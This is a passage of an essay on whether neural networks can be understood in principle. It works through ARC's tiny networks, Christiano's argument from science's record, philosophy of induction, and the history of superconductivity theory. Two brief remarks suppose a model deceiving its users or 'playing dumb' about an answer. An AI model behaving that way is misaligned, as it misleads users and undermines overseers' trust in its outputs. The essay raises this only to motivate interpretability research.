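# Can neural networks be understood in principle? The argument from science's record with complex physical systems

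## What a neural network is and what it would mean to understand one

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through long chains of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by come from training, an automatic procedure that adjusts them until the outputs are good. Large networks write prose, predict the shapes of proteins and play Go better than any person. Engineers can read every number in such a network, but nobody can fully explain why it behaves as it does.

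People disagree about whether anyone could ever understand a neural network. One argument for optimism is that physicists and chemists have explained other systems with enormous numbers of interacting parts, such as metals, magnets and molecules, and networks may differ from those only in degree. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, holds a version of this view, but nobody has proved it. How much the argument could establish depends on what a network is and what would count as understanding one.

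### A network small enough to read

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of very small networks, and the smallest one that ARC analyses there has ten adjustable numbers. Its task is to take in two numbers, $x_0$ and then $x_1$, and report the position of the second-largest, which with only two numbers means the smaller one. ARC worked out by hand a setting of the ten numbers that does this perfectly. Written out in full, the network is:

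$$a_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0),\qquad b_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0)$$

$$a_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-a_1+b_1+x_1),\qquad b_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1-b_1-x_1)$$

$$s_0=a_2-b_2,\qquad s_1=-a_2+b_2$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The quantities $a$ and $b$ are the network's two neurons, and their values on a given input are the network's activations. The coefficients, each 1 or −1, are the parameters, or weights. Two apply to the input and are reused at both steps, four link the neurons to each other, and four produce the output. A layer is one round of multiplying, adding and applying ReLU. This network applies the same layer twice and then computes a score for each position. The position with the higher score is its answer. Given 3 and then 5, the neurons' values are 3 and 0 after the first step and 2 and 0 after the second. The scores are 2 and −2, so the answer is the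 first position, where the 3 was.

A little algebra shows that the network subtracts one number from the other and checks the sign. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=x$ for every $x$, the scores from the second step simplify to $x_1-x_0$ and $x_0-x_1$.

People don't normally set weights by hand. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are. To compute the loss for this task, we first convert the scores into probabilities, giving the first position $e^{s_0}/(e^{s_0}+e^{s_1})$, and then take minus the logarithm of the probability on the right answer. With scores of 2 and −2, that probability is 0.982 and the loss is 0.018. Suppose the weight linking $a_2$ to $s_0$ were 0 instead of 1. The scores would be 0 and −2, and the loss would be 0.127. The slope of the loss with respect to that weight is about −0.24, so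 raising the weight lowers the loss. Gradient descent therefore raises the weight slightly. With a step size of 0.5, it moves from 0 to 0.12 and the loss falls to 0.101. Training does this for all the weights at once, repeatedly, on many examples. ARC's trained network has the same pattern of signs as the hand-made version but uneven magnitudes, and it gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong.

A large language model works on the same principles but is much larger. Its inputs are tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for most of training its loss measures how badly it predicts the next token in a text. In November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the largest open models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would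 take almost 89,000 years to read at one per second. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, the earlier Kimi K3 has 93 layers and uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any single token. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 15.5 trillion tokens.

### Complexity is the obstacle

The developer of a network has all the ingredients in hand. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four: the architecture (the layout of layers and connections), the data, the task as expressed in the loss, and the learning rule. The simplest learning rule fits on one line,

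$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together, $\eta$ for the step size and $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ for the slopes of the loss. Physicists usually have to infer a system's equations of motion from observation. Here the equations are available from the start, and a researcher can record every weight, activation and slope along the way. A company may keep its weights or data private, but that is secrecy towards outsiders and leaves its own engineers no wiser.

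Simon and colleagues conclude that neural networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because their workings are hidden. A network has a great many parameters, which all influence one another's updates nonlinearly. But developers do lack a description of the process that produced the training examples, though they have the examples themselves. For a language model, those examples are more or less everything people have written down, and Simon and colleagues grant that such data has resisted simple characterisation.

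Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare studying a neural network to being a physicist who knows all the fundamental forces, sees every particle with the naked eye and can move atoms at will. The physicist would still have work to do, which they describe using three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr. For the ten-parameter network, the computational level is the goal (find the smaller number), the algorithmic level is the method (subtract and check the sign), and the implementation level is the multiplying, adding and clipping with the ten weights. Engineers know a large network's implementation completely but mostly don't know its algorithm. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, acknowledges that when a model summarises a financial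 document, its developers have no precise idea why it chooses one word over another.

### Five things "understanding" can mean

Thompson (2021) points out in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that whether something is a black box depends on what one wants to know about it. A network is fully transparent to someone who wants to know the mathematical function it computes. If that person still feels ignorant, they must want to know something else. People who argue about whether networks can be understood often have different goals in mind, and there are at least five such goals.

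| Sense | What someone who has it can do | What they may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction without running | Work out a figure, such as an error rate, from the weights and with less computing than a test would take | A reason that anyone can follow |
| Coarse description | Describe a system through a few large-scale quantities, as pressure and temperature describe a gas | Almost all the microscopic detail |
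| Aggregate theory | Predict averages over many networks or training runs | Knowledge of what one particular network has learned |
| Exhaustive explanation | Account for all the learned structure in one network | Brevity |
| Human grasp | Follow the account and apply it to new questions | Completeness |

Coarse description and aggregate theory are easy to confuse because both discard detail. A tyre gauge gives a coarse description of one particular tyre. A life insurer's mortality table is an aggregate theory. It predicts how many of 100,000 policyholders will die next year, but not which ones. Simon and colleagues mostly want an aggregate theory of training, and they consider the loss of detail a virtue because a map showing every detail of the world would be as big as the world. But someone worried that a particular model might deceive its users needs knowledge of that specific model.

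In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and the particular circumstances. By that standard, every output of every neural network already has an explanation. The laws are the rules of arithmetic, the circumstances are the weights and the input, and the derivation is the computation. Almost nobody finds this satisfying, which suggests that deriving an output is not enough to explain it.

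A rival tradition holds that explaining something means showing its mechanism: the relevant parts, how they fit together, and the unbroken chain of causes by which they produce the result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability, the research field that tries to identify the features and algorithms inside trained networks, as the search for such explanations. They argue that the relevant parts are hard to identify because they are generally neither the network's neurons nor its parameters. Researchers have to posit them, as physicists once posited subatomic particles, and then check that they are real.

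Researchers can check whether a network uses a pattern of activity by intervening on the pattern. A pattern might track some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in French, without the network using it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, count a pattern as representing a property only if it passes three tests. The pattern must carry information about the property, removing that information must damage the network's performance, and inserting false information must cause the corresponding mistake.

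They also distinguish two ways for an explanation to fit. It is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. For example, the explanation that the ten-parameter network "sorts the two numbers and reports where the second one came from" always gives the right answer, but the network does no sorting. Testing only inputs and outputs could not reveal this error.

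### Four hard cases

A lookup table, which lists every input beside its output, predicts perfectly but gives no reason for any output. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) describes a circuit of logic gates that has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE in all 256 possible cases. The reason is in the wiring, which a table of those cases doesn't record. The lower half of the circuit computes the opposite of the upper half, and the last gate outputs TRUE whenever either half does.

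ARC scores such accounts by how much surprise they leave unexplained, measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a coin landing the way someone called it. Any surprising coincidence within the account also counts toward the total. Checking all 256 cases with no explanation gives a total of 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three times in four on random inputs, lowers the total to about 107. The full account totals 23 bits: one for the last gate, 15 for the arrangement of NOT gates in the two halves, and 7 for the pairing of each AND in one half with an OR in the other.

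Sometimes, though, a lookup table is the best explanation available. It is an empirical regularity that the capital of Australia is Canberra and not Sydney. A network learns this from the training data, and nothing in the network's workings explains it further. ARC accepts a lookup table as a good enough explanation of memorised facts whenever no other account has a lower total surprise.

**An untrained network.** Before training, a network's weights are random. If each weight in the ten-parameter design is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, the two outputs are interchangeable, so the average accuracy over many draws must be one half, counting ties as half right. This is an exact theory of the aggregate, but it doesn't predict the accuracy of any single draw. A draw that landed near ARC's hand-made weights would be right almost always, and reversing the signs of its output weights would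 make it wrong almost always.

A complete explanation of an untrained network need only say that its weights are random, because the network has no learned structure to explain. ARC builds on this idea with what it calls heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by assuming independence wherever nobody has pointed out any structure. The standard example is the share of zeros among the decimal digits of π. Nobody has proved that it is one tenth, but treating the digits as random gives one tenth as the best guess, which can be revised if somebody finds a pattern. Someone with this kind of account of a random network understands it about as well as anyone can, but still has to run it to learn what it does with a particular input.

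Simulation can give a good estimate of a network's accuracy: run the network on 10,000 questions and count the right answers. This is sampling, and it works equally well for someone who knows nothing about the network's insides. Thompson repeats Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener's old joke that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one.

ARC's analysis of its trained ten-parameter network goes further, deriving the error rate from how the network works. The gap between the two scores is $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, where the coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ (unrelated to the neurons above) depend on which of six wedge-shaped regions of the plane the input falls in. If the two coefficients were equal, the network would switch its answer exactly where the two numbers are equal. In the two regions where this balance matters, the coefficients differ by about one part in 2,048. This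 tilts the switching line slightly, so the network gets about one input in $2\pi\times 2^{11}$, or 13,000, wrong, which closely matches the measured rate. The calculation took a handful of operations, where sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. It also shows that the errors occur when the two numbers are nearly equal. An account that derives a system's behaviour from the workings of its parts in this way is called a mechanistic explanation.

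ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* considers the simple fact that the words "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together in the output of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. An argument explaining this might itself need up to 175 billion parameters. No person could read an argument that long, but a computer might find it, check it, and use it to answer questions about the model.

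People disagree about whether this counts as understanding. The neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, whose position Thompson discusses, hold that any meaningful understanding of a network must compress into something a person can take in, such as a textbook. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also tie understanding to compression, but note that a zip file compresses its contents without explaining them. An argument of 175 billion numbers is no shorter than the network. It is far shorter than a table of everything the network would output on every possible text, but so is the network itself, so length cannot distinguish an explanation from a copy. A better test is whether the argument lets us answer questions with less computation than running the network takes, and a machine-readable explanation could pass it.

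A short, readable explanation of a network can make people feel they understand it and still be false. Thompson warns against mistaking this feeling for understanding, and quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's remark that the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding.

### Must a person be able to follow it?

Most interpretability researchers want explanations that people can use, so they have to assume that people can understand what networks contain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It covers intelligences that carry explanatory knowledge implicitly, as networks do when they generalise, meaning that they handle cases outside their training data by exploiting real structure in that data. The strong form of the principle states that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of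 such an intelligence, and the weak form states that they can understand most of it.

The threat to the principle comes from what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts. A network may use many concepts that people do not have. People could learn some of these with the help of good explanations, better notation and software. Alien concepts are those that people could not learn even with such help, but that still matter to what the network does. If a network relied heavily on them, a researcher could study its features indefinitely without understanding them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard even the weak principle as a precondition for their field, and suggest that a convincing refutation should lead researchers to reconsider what they work on.

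They acknowledge that they offer no argument for the principle. Nobody has defined the "explanatory complexity class" within which one mind can understand another, or settled how to measure "most" of a network's behaviour. Their guiding analogy, from the physicist David Deutsch, is that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so perhaps any mind of the right class can understand any other. The analogy is weak because simulating something doesn't require understanding it. A person with enough paper and time could carry out all the arithmetic of a 2.8-trillion-parameter network and still not understand the network. For now, the principle is best read as a clear statement of what the field takes for granted.

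ARC does not require an explanation that a human can comprehend, which it thinks is probably a much harder goal than finding any explanation at all. It aims for a mathematical object that a computer can search for and evaluate, and it describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not as "interpretability". Alien concepts would be no special obstacle, since nobody has to grasp them. ARC's standard is stricter than the usual one in another respect, so a result could meet either standard and fail the other. An account of a network's features that satisfies a human reader may ignore thousands of small interactions, whereas ARC wants an estimate whose error it can measure, including the error from ignoring those interactions.

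### In principle and in practice

A network is understandable in principle if an explanation of it exists and someone could state it. It is understandable in practice if someone can find and use that explanation with the time and computing power available. Amodei draws a different distinction when he lists snowflakes, economies and brain development among the things people understand "at the level of principles but not in detail". People have a coarse description or an aggregate theory of these things, but not an exhaustive explanation.

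Taken loosely, the claim that networks are understandable in principle is trivially true, because a network is a finite list of numbers with known rules for combining them, and that is already a complete description. A lookup table of its behaviour also exists in the mathematical sense, though for texts of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 it would have $10^{500}$ rows, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The claim becomes interesting only if we exclude copies of the network and any lookup tables that could be avoided. Its defenders must then mean that, for whatever a network has learned beyond brute facts, there is an account that derives the behaviour from the parts and takes less work to use than running the network. The claim that humans could also grasp this account goes further, and needs something like Explanatory Optimism to support it.

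Understanding in practice depends on who is trying, when, and with what tools. Thompson draws on the philosopher Henk de Regt, who argues that whether scientists find a theory intelligible depends on their skills and changes over time, so a theory that baffles one generation can be useful to the next. The available computing power also changes. Even if an explanation existed for every network, finding it could take longer than training the network did. Networks would then be understandable in principle, but that wouldn't help a developer who had to release one by a deadline.

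## The argument from past scientific success, premise by premise

People who believe that networks can be understood argue mostly from science's past success with other complex systems. This is the track-record argument, and its fullest recent statement is Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), which explains why he went back to running ARC.

### Christiano's version

Christiano starts with computational experiments, such as simulating billiard balls on a table, running a simple search algorithm on random logic puzzles, or counting how often random numbers are prime. Someone can try to predict the results by mechanistic analysis, which means following the statistics of the computation and deducing how they change. These predictions are often wrong at first. For example, the balls may unexpectedly gather at one side of the table, or an algorithm predicted to succeed 1% of the time may succeed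 99% of the time. But "in essentially every case", Christiano writes, people have eventually understood the system well enough for the analysis to roughly match the experiment.

Prime numbers are an example. A number near a million is prime if no prime up to about 1,000 divides it. Half of all numbers are divisible by 2, a third by 3, a fifth by 5, and so on. If divisibility by different primes were independent, about 8.1% of numbers near a million would be prime, but the true figure is about 7.2%. Divisibility is not quite independent because, for example, no number near a million is divisible by 101, 103 and 107 together, since their product is 1,113,121. The prime number theorem, proved in 1896, gives a better estimate of one in ln(1,000,000), which is 7.2%.

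Christiano acknowledges that machine learning is the glaring exception. Anyone can give random maths problems to GPT-5.6, an OpenAI language model, and measure what fraction it solves, but nobody can predict that fraction by analysing how the model works. ARC hypothesises that machine learning systems nonetheless differ from other computational systems only in complexity. If so, an explanation of GPT-5.6 exists, and predictions based on it would match experiment about as well as estimates in physics or number theory do.

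ARC's plan rests on two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it was. In the lecture *Explaining computational phenomena*, Christiano (2026) supports both bets with the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have found thousands of phenomena by hand and reliably explained them the same way. Gradient descent now finds far more complex behaviours, so perhaps it could find their explanations too.

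### Three premises and a conclusion

Physics is only a minor part of this account. Christiano remarks that physicists who meet an unexplained phenomenon "will throw grad students at it until it makes sense". Simon and colleagues rely more on physics, comparing the theory they expect to classical, statistical and quantum mechanics. Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, mentions condensed matter physics only as a source of test problems.

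None of these writers rests the case on condensed matter physics or quantum chemistry, although both fields suit it well. Researchers there knew the microscopic law, meaning the rule that governs a system's smallest parts, and complexity was what held them back. The following version, which does cite those fields, is a reconstruction:

1. Science has repeatedly explained complex systems that at first looked hopeless, including metals, magnets and molecules.
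2. Neural networks do not differ in kind from those systems.
3. Success in explaining some systems carries over to other systems that are alike in the relevant respects.

Therefore, neural networks can be understood.

There is a gap between premises 2 and 3, because two systems can be the same in kind and still differ in a respect that matters. Newton's law of gravity yields a simple formula for the orbits of two bodies, but once a third is added, no comparable formula covers the general case. So a defender who calls a system "only quantitatively more complex" also has to show that the methods that worked before still work despite the added complexity.

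Some sceptics reject premise 2. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) grants that brains and large collections of molecules are complex too, but objects that abstractions in other sciences have components with well-defined features, while the features that networks learn are hard to interpret. *AI and World Models* (2026) disputes the conclusion, arguing that a theory of a network would be "a vast, unstructured catalogue of facts" and that getting a prediction from it would require running the network. ARC's calculation of the ten-parameter network's error rate is a counterexample to the claim about prediction, but that claim could still be true of networks with trillions of parameters.

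### How much a record can support

The premises of the track-record argument could all be true and its conclusion still false, because the argument combines induction, which reasons from observed cases to unobserved ones, with analogy, which reasons from known similarities to a further one. The argument would be valid if we read premise 3 to mean that success *always* carries over, but then nobody would know whether premise 3 was true.

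An old formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a feel for what a record is worth. Suppose scientists had tried to explain $n$ systems and succeeded every time, and we knew nothing else. The probability that they would also succeed with all of the next $m$ systems is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 50 successes in 50 attempts, the chance of success with the next system is 51 in 52, or 98%. The chance of succeeding with all of the next 50 is only about 50%, and with all of the next 1,000 it is about 5%. A good record can therefore make it likely that scientists will explain one more system while giving little support to the claim that they can explain every system. Unrecorded failures would also lower the chance for the next system. With 20 failures alongside the 50 successes, it would be 51 in 72, or 71%.

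These figures depend on the assumptions that the next system comes from the same population as the earlier ones, as premise 2 asserts, and that each success is separate evidence. Fifty explained metals might amount to only one independent success, so the variety of the systems matters as much as their number. Christiano's examples are varied, since billiard balls, search algorithms and prime numbers have little in common.

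His record is weaker on failures. *Returning to ARC* contains no tally of attempts, and the word "eventually" lets any unsolved problem count as unfinished instead of failed. Scientists may also avoid problems that look hopeless, which would make the record look better than it should. Winer's account for ARC has a similar problem. He concedes that particular heuristic arguments can be badly wrong, but maintains that whenever one fails, a more sophisticated argument would explain the failure, a claim that no list of failures could refute.

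ARC has since made its position easier to test. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, criticized ARC for drawing no clear line between what it must explain and what it could accept as an empirical regularity. Christiano replied that in 2025 ARC thought it might have to accept some logical facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, as brute facts. It now holds that everything in a purely computational system has an explanation, including how much losing its queen hurts a chess network's chances against a particular opponent. On this view, empirical regularities arise only when the inputs come from an unknown source, such as human writing. If ARC fails to explain a network in a fully specified environment, it therefore can't attribute the failure to unexplained regularities in the data.

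The strength of the argument also depends on which cases count as comparable. Christiano sees almost nothing but success among computational experiments in general, but the record for trained networks is short and poor. He says that explaining the tiny networks in *AlgZoo* to ARC's standard would be "a huge milestone", and Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of the kind of structure its methods would have to handle. Optimists can fairly reply that people have worked on the problem for only a few years. But someone who counted only trained networks would have little reason for confidence, and premise 2 is the only reason to count anything else.

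### Norton's objection to general rules

The philosopher John D. Norton would distrust Laplace's formula as a general guide. He argued in 2003 that no universal rule separates good inductions from bad ones, and that each induction gets its strength from facts about its own subject. For example, some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so presumably all samples do, because bismuth is an element and pure samples of an element generally share a melting point. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, but it would be foolish to use the same form of inference to conclude that all wax does, because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

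Norton treats analogies the same way. Galileo saw dark patches on the Moon change as sunlight advanced across them, much as shadows in a valley change at sunrise, and inferred that the Moon had mountains. The inference was sound because light casts shadows the same way in both places, regardless of how many other features the Moon and the Earth shared.

Complex systems that once looked hopeless may vary in kind, like samples of wax, rather than being uniform, like samples of bismuth. The simplest theory of gases works because molecules in a thin gas move almost independently of one another, so their average behaviour is easy to calculate. That fact supports inferences about other thin gases, but it doesn't directly support inferences about neural networks, because training adjusts all of a network's weights together. On Norton's view, a defender of the track-record argument has to identify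 the fact that made each past success possible and then show that networks share it.

If each success depended on a different fact, the successes would not be evidence for a general law that complex systems are understandable. They would still show that scientists are good at finding facts they can use, which is some reason to expect them to find one about neural networks. That would justify trying to understand networks, but it would be a much weaker reason to expect complete explanations.

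ARC does have a candidate for a fact that would cover every case, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the "no-coincidence principle". Roughly, if a striking pattern appears in mathematics, there is a reason for it. *A computational no-coincidence principle* presents a computational version, and ARC describes its belief in that version as "at least partly load-bearing" for its agenda. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, observes that one could argue for the principle by induction, since mathematicians can usually find reasons for outrageous coincidences. He also observes that the principle could justify induction, since a pattern that exists for a reason may well continue. Either argument is reasonable alone, but relying on both would be circular.

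### Potts's argument from biology

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) uses biology as the precedent to answer sceptics who think that, as models become better and more complex, faithful explanations of them will become too complex to be useful. He argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Since biologists are undaunted by their task, he thinks AI researchers should be as ambitious.

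Christiano reasons from explained systems to networks that are more complex, whereas Potts reasons from a harder problem to one he thinks is easier. If Potts is right about the difficulty, his inference is safer, because it does not assume that old methods will cope with greater complexity. However, he appeals to biologists' ambition, not their results, so he mainly gives a reason to try. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* adds the missing claim that scientists have made remarkable progress on biological systems by studying them at different levels of abstraction. It also points out that researchers can measure and alter anything inside a network, which biologists cannot do with an organism. Goodfire is an interpretability company with an interest in optimism, though it concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour can ultimately be explained.

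Better access makes up for poor measurement but doesn't remove complexity, which is the main obstacle to understanding a network. The weights also came from training rather than human design, and being man-made wouldn't guarantee that they could be understood anyway. ARC's Winer notes that most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what it does. This would be true even though the program was closed, deterministic and man-made.

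Potts allows that the sceptics might be right about current approaches to explanation, but he expects that researchers can find better ones. If his livelihood depended on judging the risk from a particular model today, he would rely on massive adversarial testing of its behaviour and invest in interpretability for the long term.

### From "some" to "every"

The conclusion that networks "can be understood" covers claims of very different strength. The odds below are those in *Returning to ARC*.

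| Conclusion | What would refute it | Christiano's odds |
|---|---|---|
| Some regularities in some networks have mechanistic explanations | Nothing; ARC has explained the error rate of a ten-parameter network | Not in question |
| Every computational regularity in every large network has an explanation, however long | A regularity that has none | Very likely |
| A computer can find these explanations at an affordable cost | Networks that cost far more to explain than to train | Less than 50-50 |
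| ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete | ARC running out of time | About 10% |

The record in physics and mathematics most strongly supports the claim that explanations exist. It is weaker evidence that finding them is practical, because "eventually" can mean decades of work by many people, and a developer needs an explanation of each new model. Christiano hopes to automate the search, but that depends on how the difficulty of explaining a model grows compared with the difficulty of training it, and past science provides only indirect evidence about this. ARC said in an earlier post that there was "no simple intuitive story" for why finding explanations should be tractable.

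An aggregate theory could succeed completely without establishing any of the table's claims about every large network. The online essay *Deep neural networks are not opaque* argues that a theory of this kind has already made networks less opaque. One reader asked how the theory would help someone tell whether GPT-3 believed its answer or was playing dumb if it wrongly named Geneva as the capital of Switzerland.

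Even ARC's most ambitious goals don't include explanations that people can understand. Christiano expects that an explanation of a chess network would let a computer predict how often the network wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games out. The explanation would not teach anyone the rules of chess. Anthropic's interpretability team did want people to understand networks fully, and long pursued this by breaking networks into interpretable components. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months.

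The 10% figure refers to a demanding set of goals. ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and use the explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot practically answer. If we take "less than 50-50" to mean 40%, for illustration, then 10% implies that ARC has about a one in four chance of achieving these goals in time, assuming efficient explanations can be found at all.

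There may not be much time. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published in November, Christiano said that if developers do not slow down, there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. He also thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

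## How physics explained matter made of very many interacting parts

A cubic centimetre of lead contains more than $10^{23}$ electrons. In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger published the equation that governs them, but nobody can use it to follow them one by one. Even in a simplified model of a magnet, where each atom can point only up or down, 300 atoms have $2^{300}$, or about $2\times10^{90}$, possible arrangements. Physicists still explained metals and magnets, by finding descriptions that don't need most of this detail.

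### Why the microscopic law is not enough

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that the same basic laws govern all ordinary matter, but denied that we can therefore work out everything else from them. He argued that large collections of particles behave in ways that require new concepts, and that finding those concepts is as fundamental as finding the laws.

His simplest example is ammonia, a pyramid with a negatively charged nitrogen atom at the top and three positively charged hydrogens at the base. In quantum mechanics, a state that never changes must be as symmetrical as the relevant laws. Those laws treat left and right alike, so ammonia in such a state cannot have a negative end and a positive end, even though its shape suggests it should. The shape and the symmetry are compatible because the nitrogen slips back and forth through the triangle of hydrogens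 about 30 billion times a second, and the unchanging state is an equal mixture of the pyramid and its mirror image.

Heavier molecules flip more slowly. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy as ammonia, flips at a tenth of the rate, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never flips. The same law governs all of them, but its symmetry is no longer a guide to the sugar molecule's shape. Physicists call this broken symmetry, meaning that a system settles into a state less symmetrical than the laws that govern it. Strictly speaking, this happens only in an infinitely large system. Physicists arrived at the idea by inspiration. Deriving it from the laws with a computer would require solving a problem with infinitely many particles and then applying the answer to a finite one, which Anderson calls impossible.

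Both sides of the argument about neural networks can use Anderson's essay. It implies that knowing every weight in a network is far from understanding it, but it also describes how physicists found the concepts they needed. *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (Ganguli, 2026) cites Anderson and the success of condensed matter physics as grounds for expecting new mathematics that will explain how networks learn and compute. Anderson was more guarded. He thought that building up from the parts to the whole was almost impossible in general, but that analysing the whole into its parts could be very fruitful.

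### Superconductivity and its failed theories

Anderson's most spectacular example is superconductivity. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered it in Leiden in 1911, when he cooled mercury to 4.2 K, about four degrees above absolute zero, and its electrical resistance abruptly vanished. In his Nobel lecture, *Macroscopic quantum phenomena from pairing in superconductors*, Robert Schrieffer says that Kamerlingh Onnes once carried a loop of superconducting wire from Leiden to Cambridge with the current still flowing in it. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Schrieffer explained superconductivity in 1957 with what physicists call BCS theory.

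Schmalian (2010), in *Failed theories of superconductivity*, reviews earlier attempts to explain superconductivity. Albert Einstein suggested in 1922 that the current in a superconductor ran along closed chains of molecules. If so, it could not cross from one superconductor into another, but Kamerlingh Onnes showed that it passes from lead to tin. Einstein had little chance of success because quantum mechanics did not yet exist.

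The next theorists who tried to explain superconductivity had the right equation but also failed. Felix Bloch and Lev Landau each proposed that the electrons' lowest-energy state carries a current spontaneously. Bloch then proved that for any state with a net current, there is a nearby state with less energy, which ruled out both proposals. Niels Bohr and Ralph Kronig thought that the electrons might form a crystal and slide through the metal as one block. Kronig published the idea, but such a crystal would get stuck on the metal's atoms. Bohr withdrew his paper at the proof stage after Bloch criticised it. Theorists joked that Bloch's "second theorem" was that every theory of superconductivity can be disproved.

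Physicists struggled to explain superconductivity partly because they were trying to explain the wrong thing. They pictured a superconductor as a metal with zero resistance, which would trap any magnetic field running through it as it cooled. In 1933, Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld found that a superconductor expels the field, whether the field was applied before or after cooling. Superconductivity is therefore a stable phase of matter, like ice, and not just extremely good conduction. Fritz and Heinz London soon captured this in an equation relating the current to the magnetic field, without specifying what the electrons were doing. This coarse description preceded the mechanistic explanation by more than 20 years. Werner Heisenberg still treated perfect conductivity as the primary fact in the 1940s. He claimed to have derived the Londons' equation, but his derivation assumed that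 there was initially no magnetic field.

In 1950, two American groups found that mercury made of heavier isotopes, whose atoms are chemically identical but weigh more, has a slightly lower critical temperature, the temperature below which it superconducts. The critical temperature varied as one over the square root of the atomic mass, so vibrations of the atoms had to be involved in superconductivity. An experiment in 1941 had missed this effect, finding that two isotopes of lead had the same critical temperature to one part in a thousand (Webb, Marsiglio and Hirsch, 2015, *Superconductivity in the elements, alloys and simple compounds*). Later measurements imply a difference of nearly five parts in a thousand.

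Even with this clue, Bardeen and Herbert Fröhlich each tried to build a theory on vibrations in 1950 and got stuck. One difficulty was that a metal's energy barely changes when it becomes superconducting. Schrieffer puts the decrease at about $10^{-8}$ electronvolts per electron, while theorists could calculate the energy of an ordinary metal only to within about 1 electronvolt per electron, an uncertainty a hundred million times larger. Most of the energy is the same in the normal and superconducting phases, so Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer calculated only the part that differs.

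### How electrons pair

The atoms of a metal have given up some of their electrons, which leaves them positively charged. A passing electron pulls nearby atoms towards it, but they are heavy and slow, and by the time they have bunched together the electron has gone. The bunch then attracts a second electron. Webb and colleagues explain that, because of the delay, the second electron is drawn to where the first one used to be. The two can therefore attract each other without coming close enough for their repulsion to overcome the attraction.

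An attraction this weak would not bind two particles in empty space. Cooper showed in 1956 that it can bind two electrons in a metal because of the other electrons there. No two electrons can occupy the same state, so the others fill the available states from the lowest energy up to a level called the Fermi energy. Two added electrons must occupy states above that level, where any attraction between them, however weak, produces a bound pair.

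Unlike molecules, these pairs overlap heavily. Each is about $10^{-4}$ cm across, while the electrons taking part are only about $10^{-6}$ cm apart, so the space that one pair occupies contains the centres of about a million others. One might have expected collisions between the pairs to break them up. In January 1957, Schrieffer wrote down a state in which each pair state is full with its own probability, independently of the rest, and chose the probabilities that gave the lowest energy. ARC's heuristic arguments also assume independence. Schrieffer had a physical reason to trust the assumption, because some $10^{19}$ pair states feed into and out of any given one, so whether that one is full at a given instant should hardly depend on whether any other is.

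In the lowest-energy state, every pair has the same total momentum. Breaking a pair takes a fixed amount of energy, 2Δ, where Δ is called the energy gap. Slowing one pair while the rest carry on takes about as much energy as breaking it, so the pairs in a current keep moving together. The current could stop only if all the pairs slowed at once, which almost never happens.

### A prediction with the metal's details cancelled out

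When the attraction is weak, BCS theory gives the critical temperature $T_c$ and the gap at absolute zero, $\Delta_0$, as

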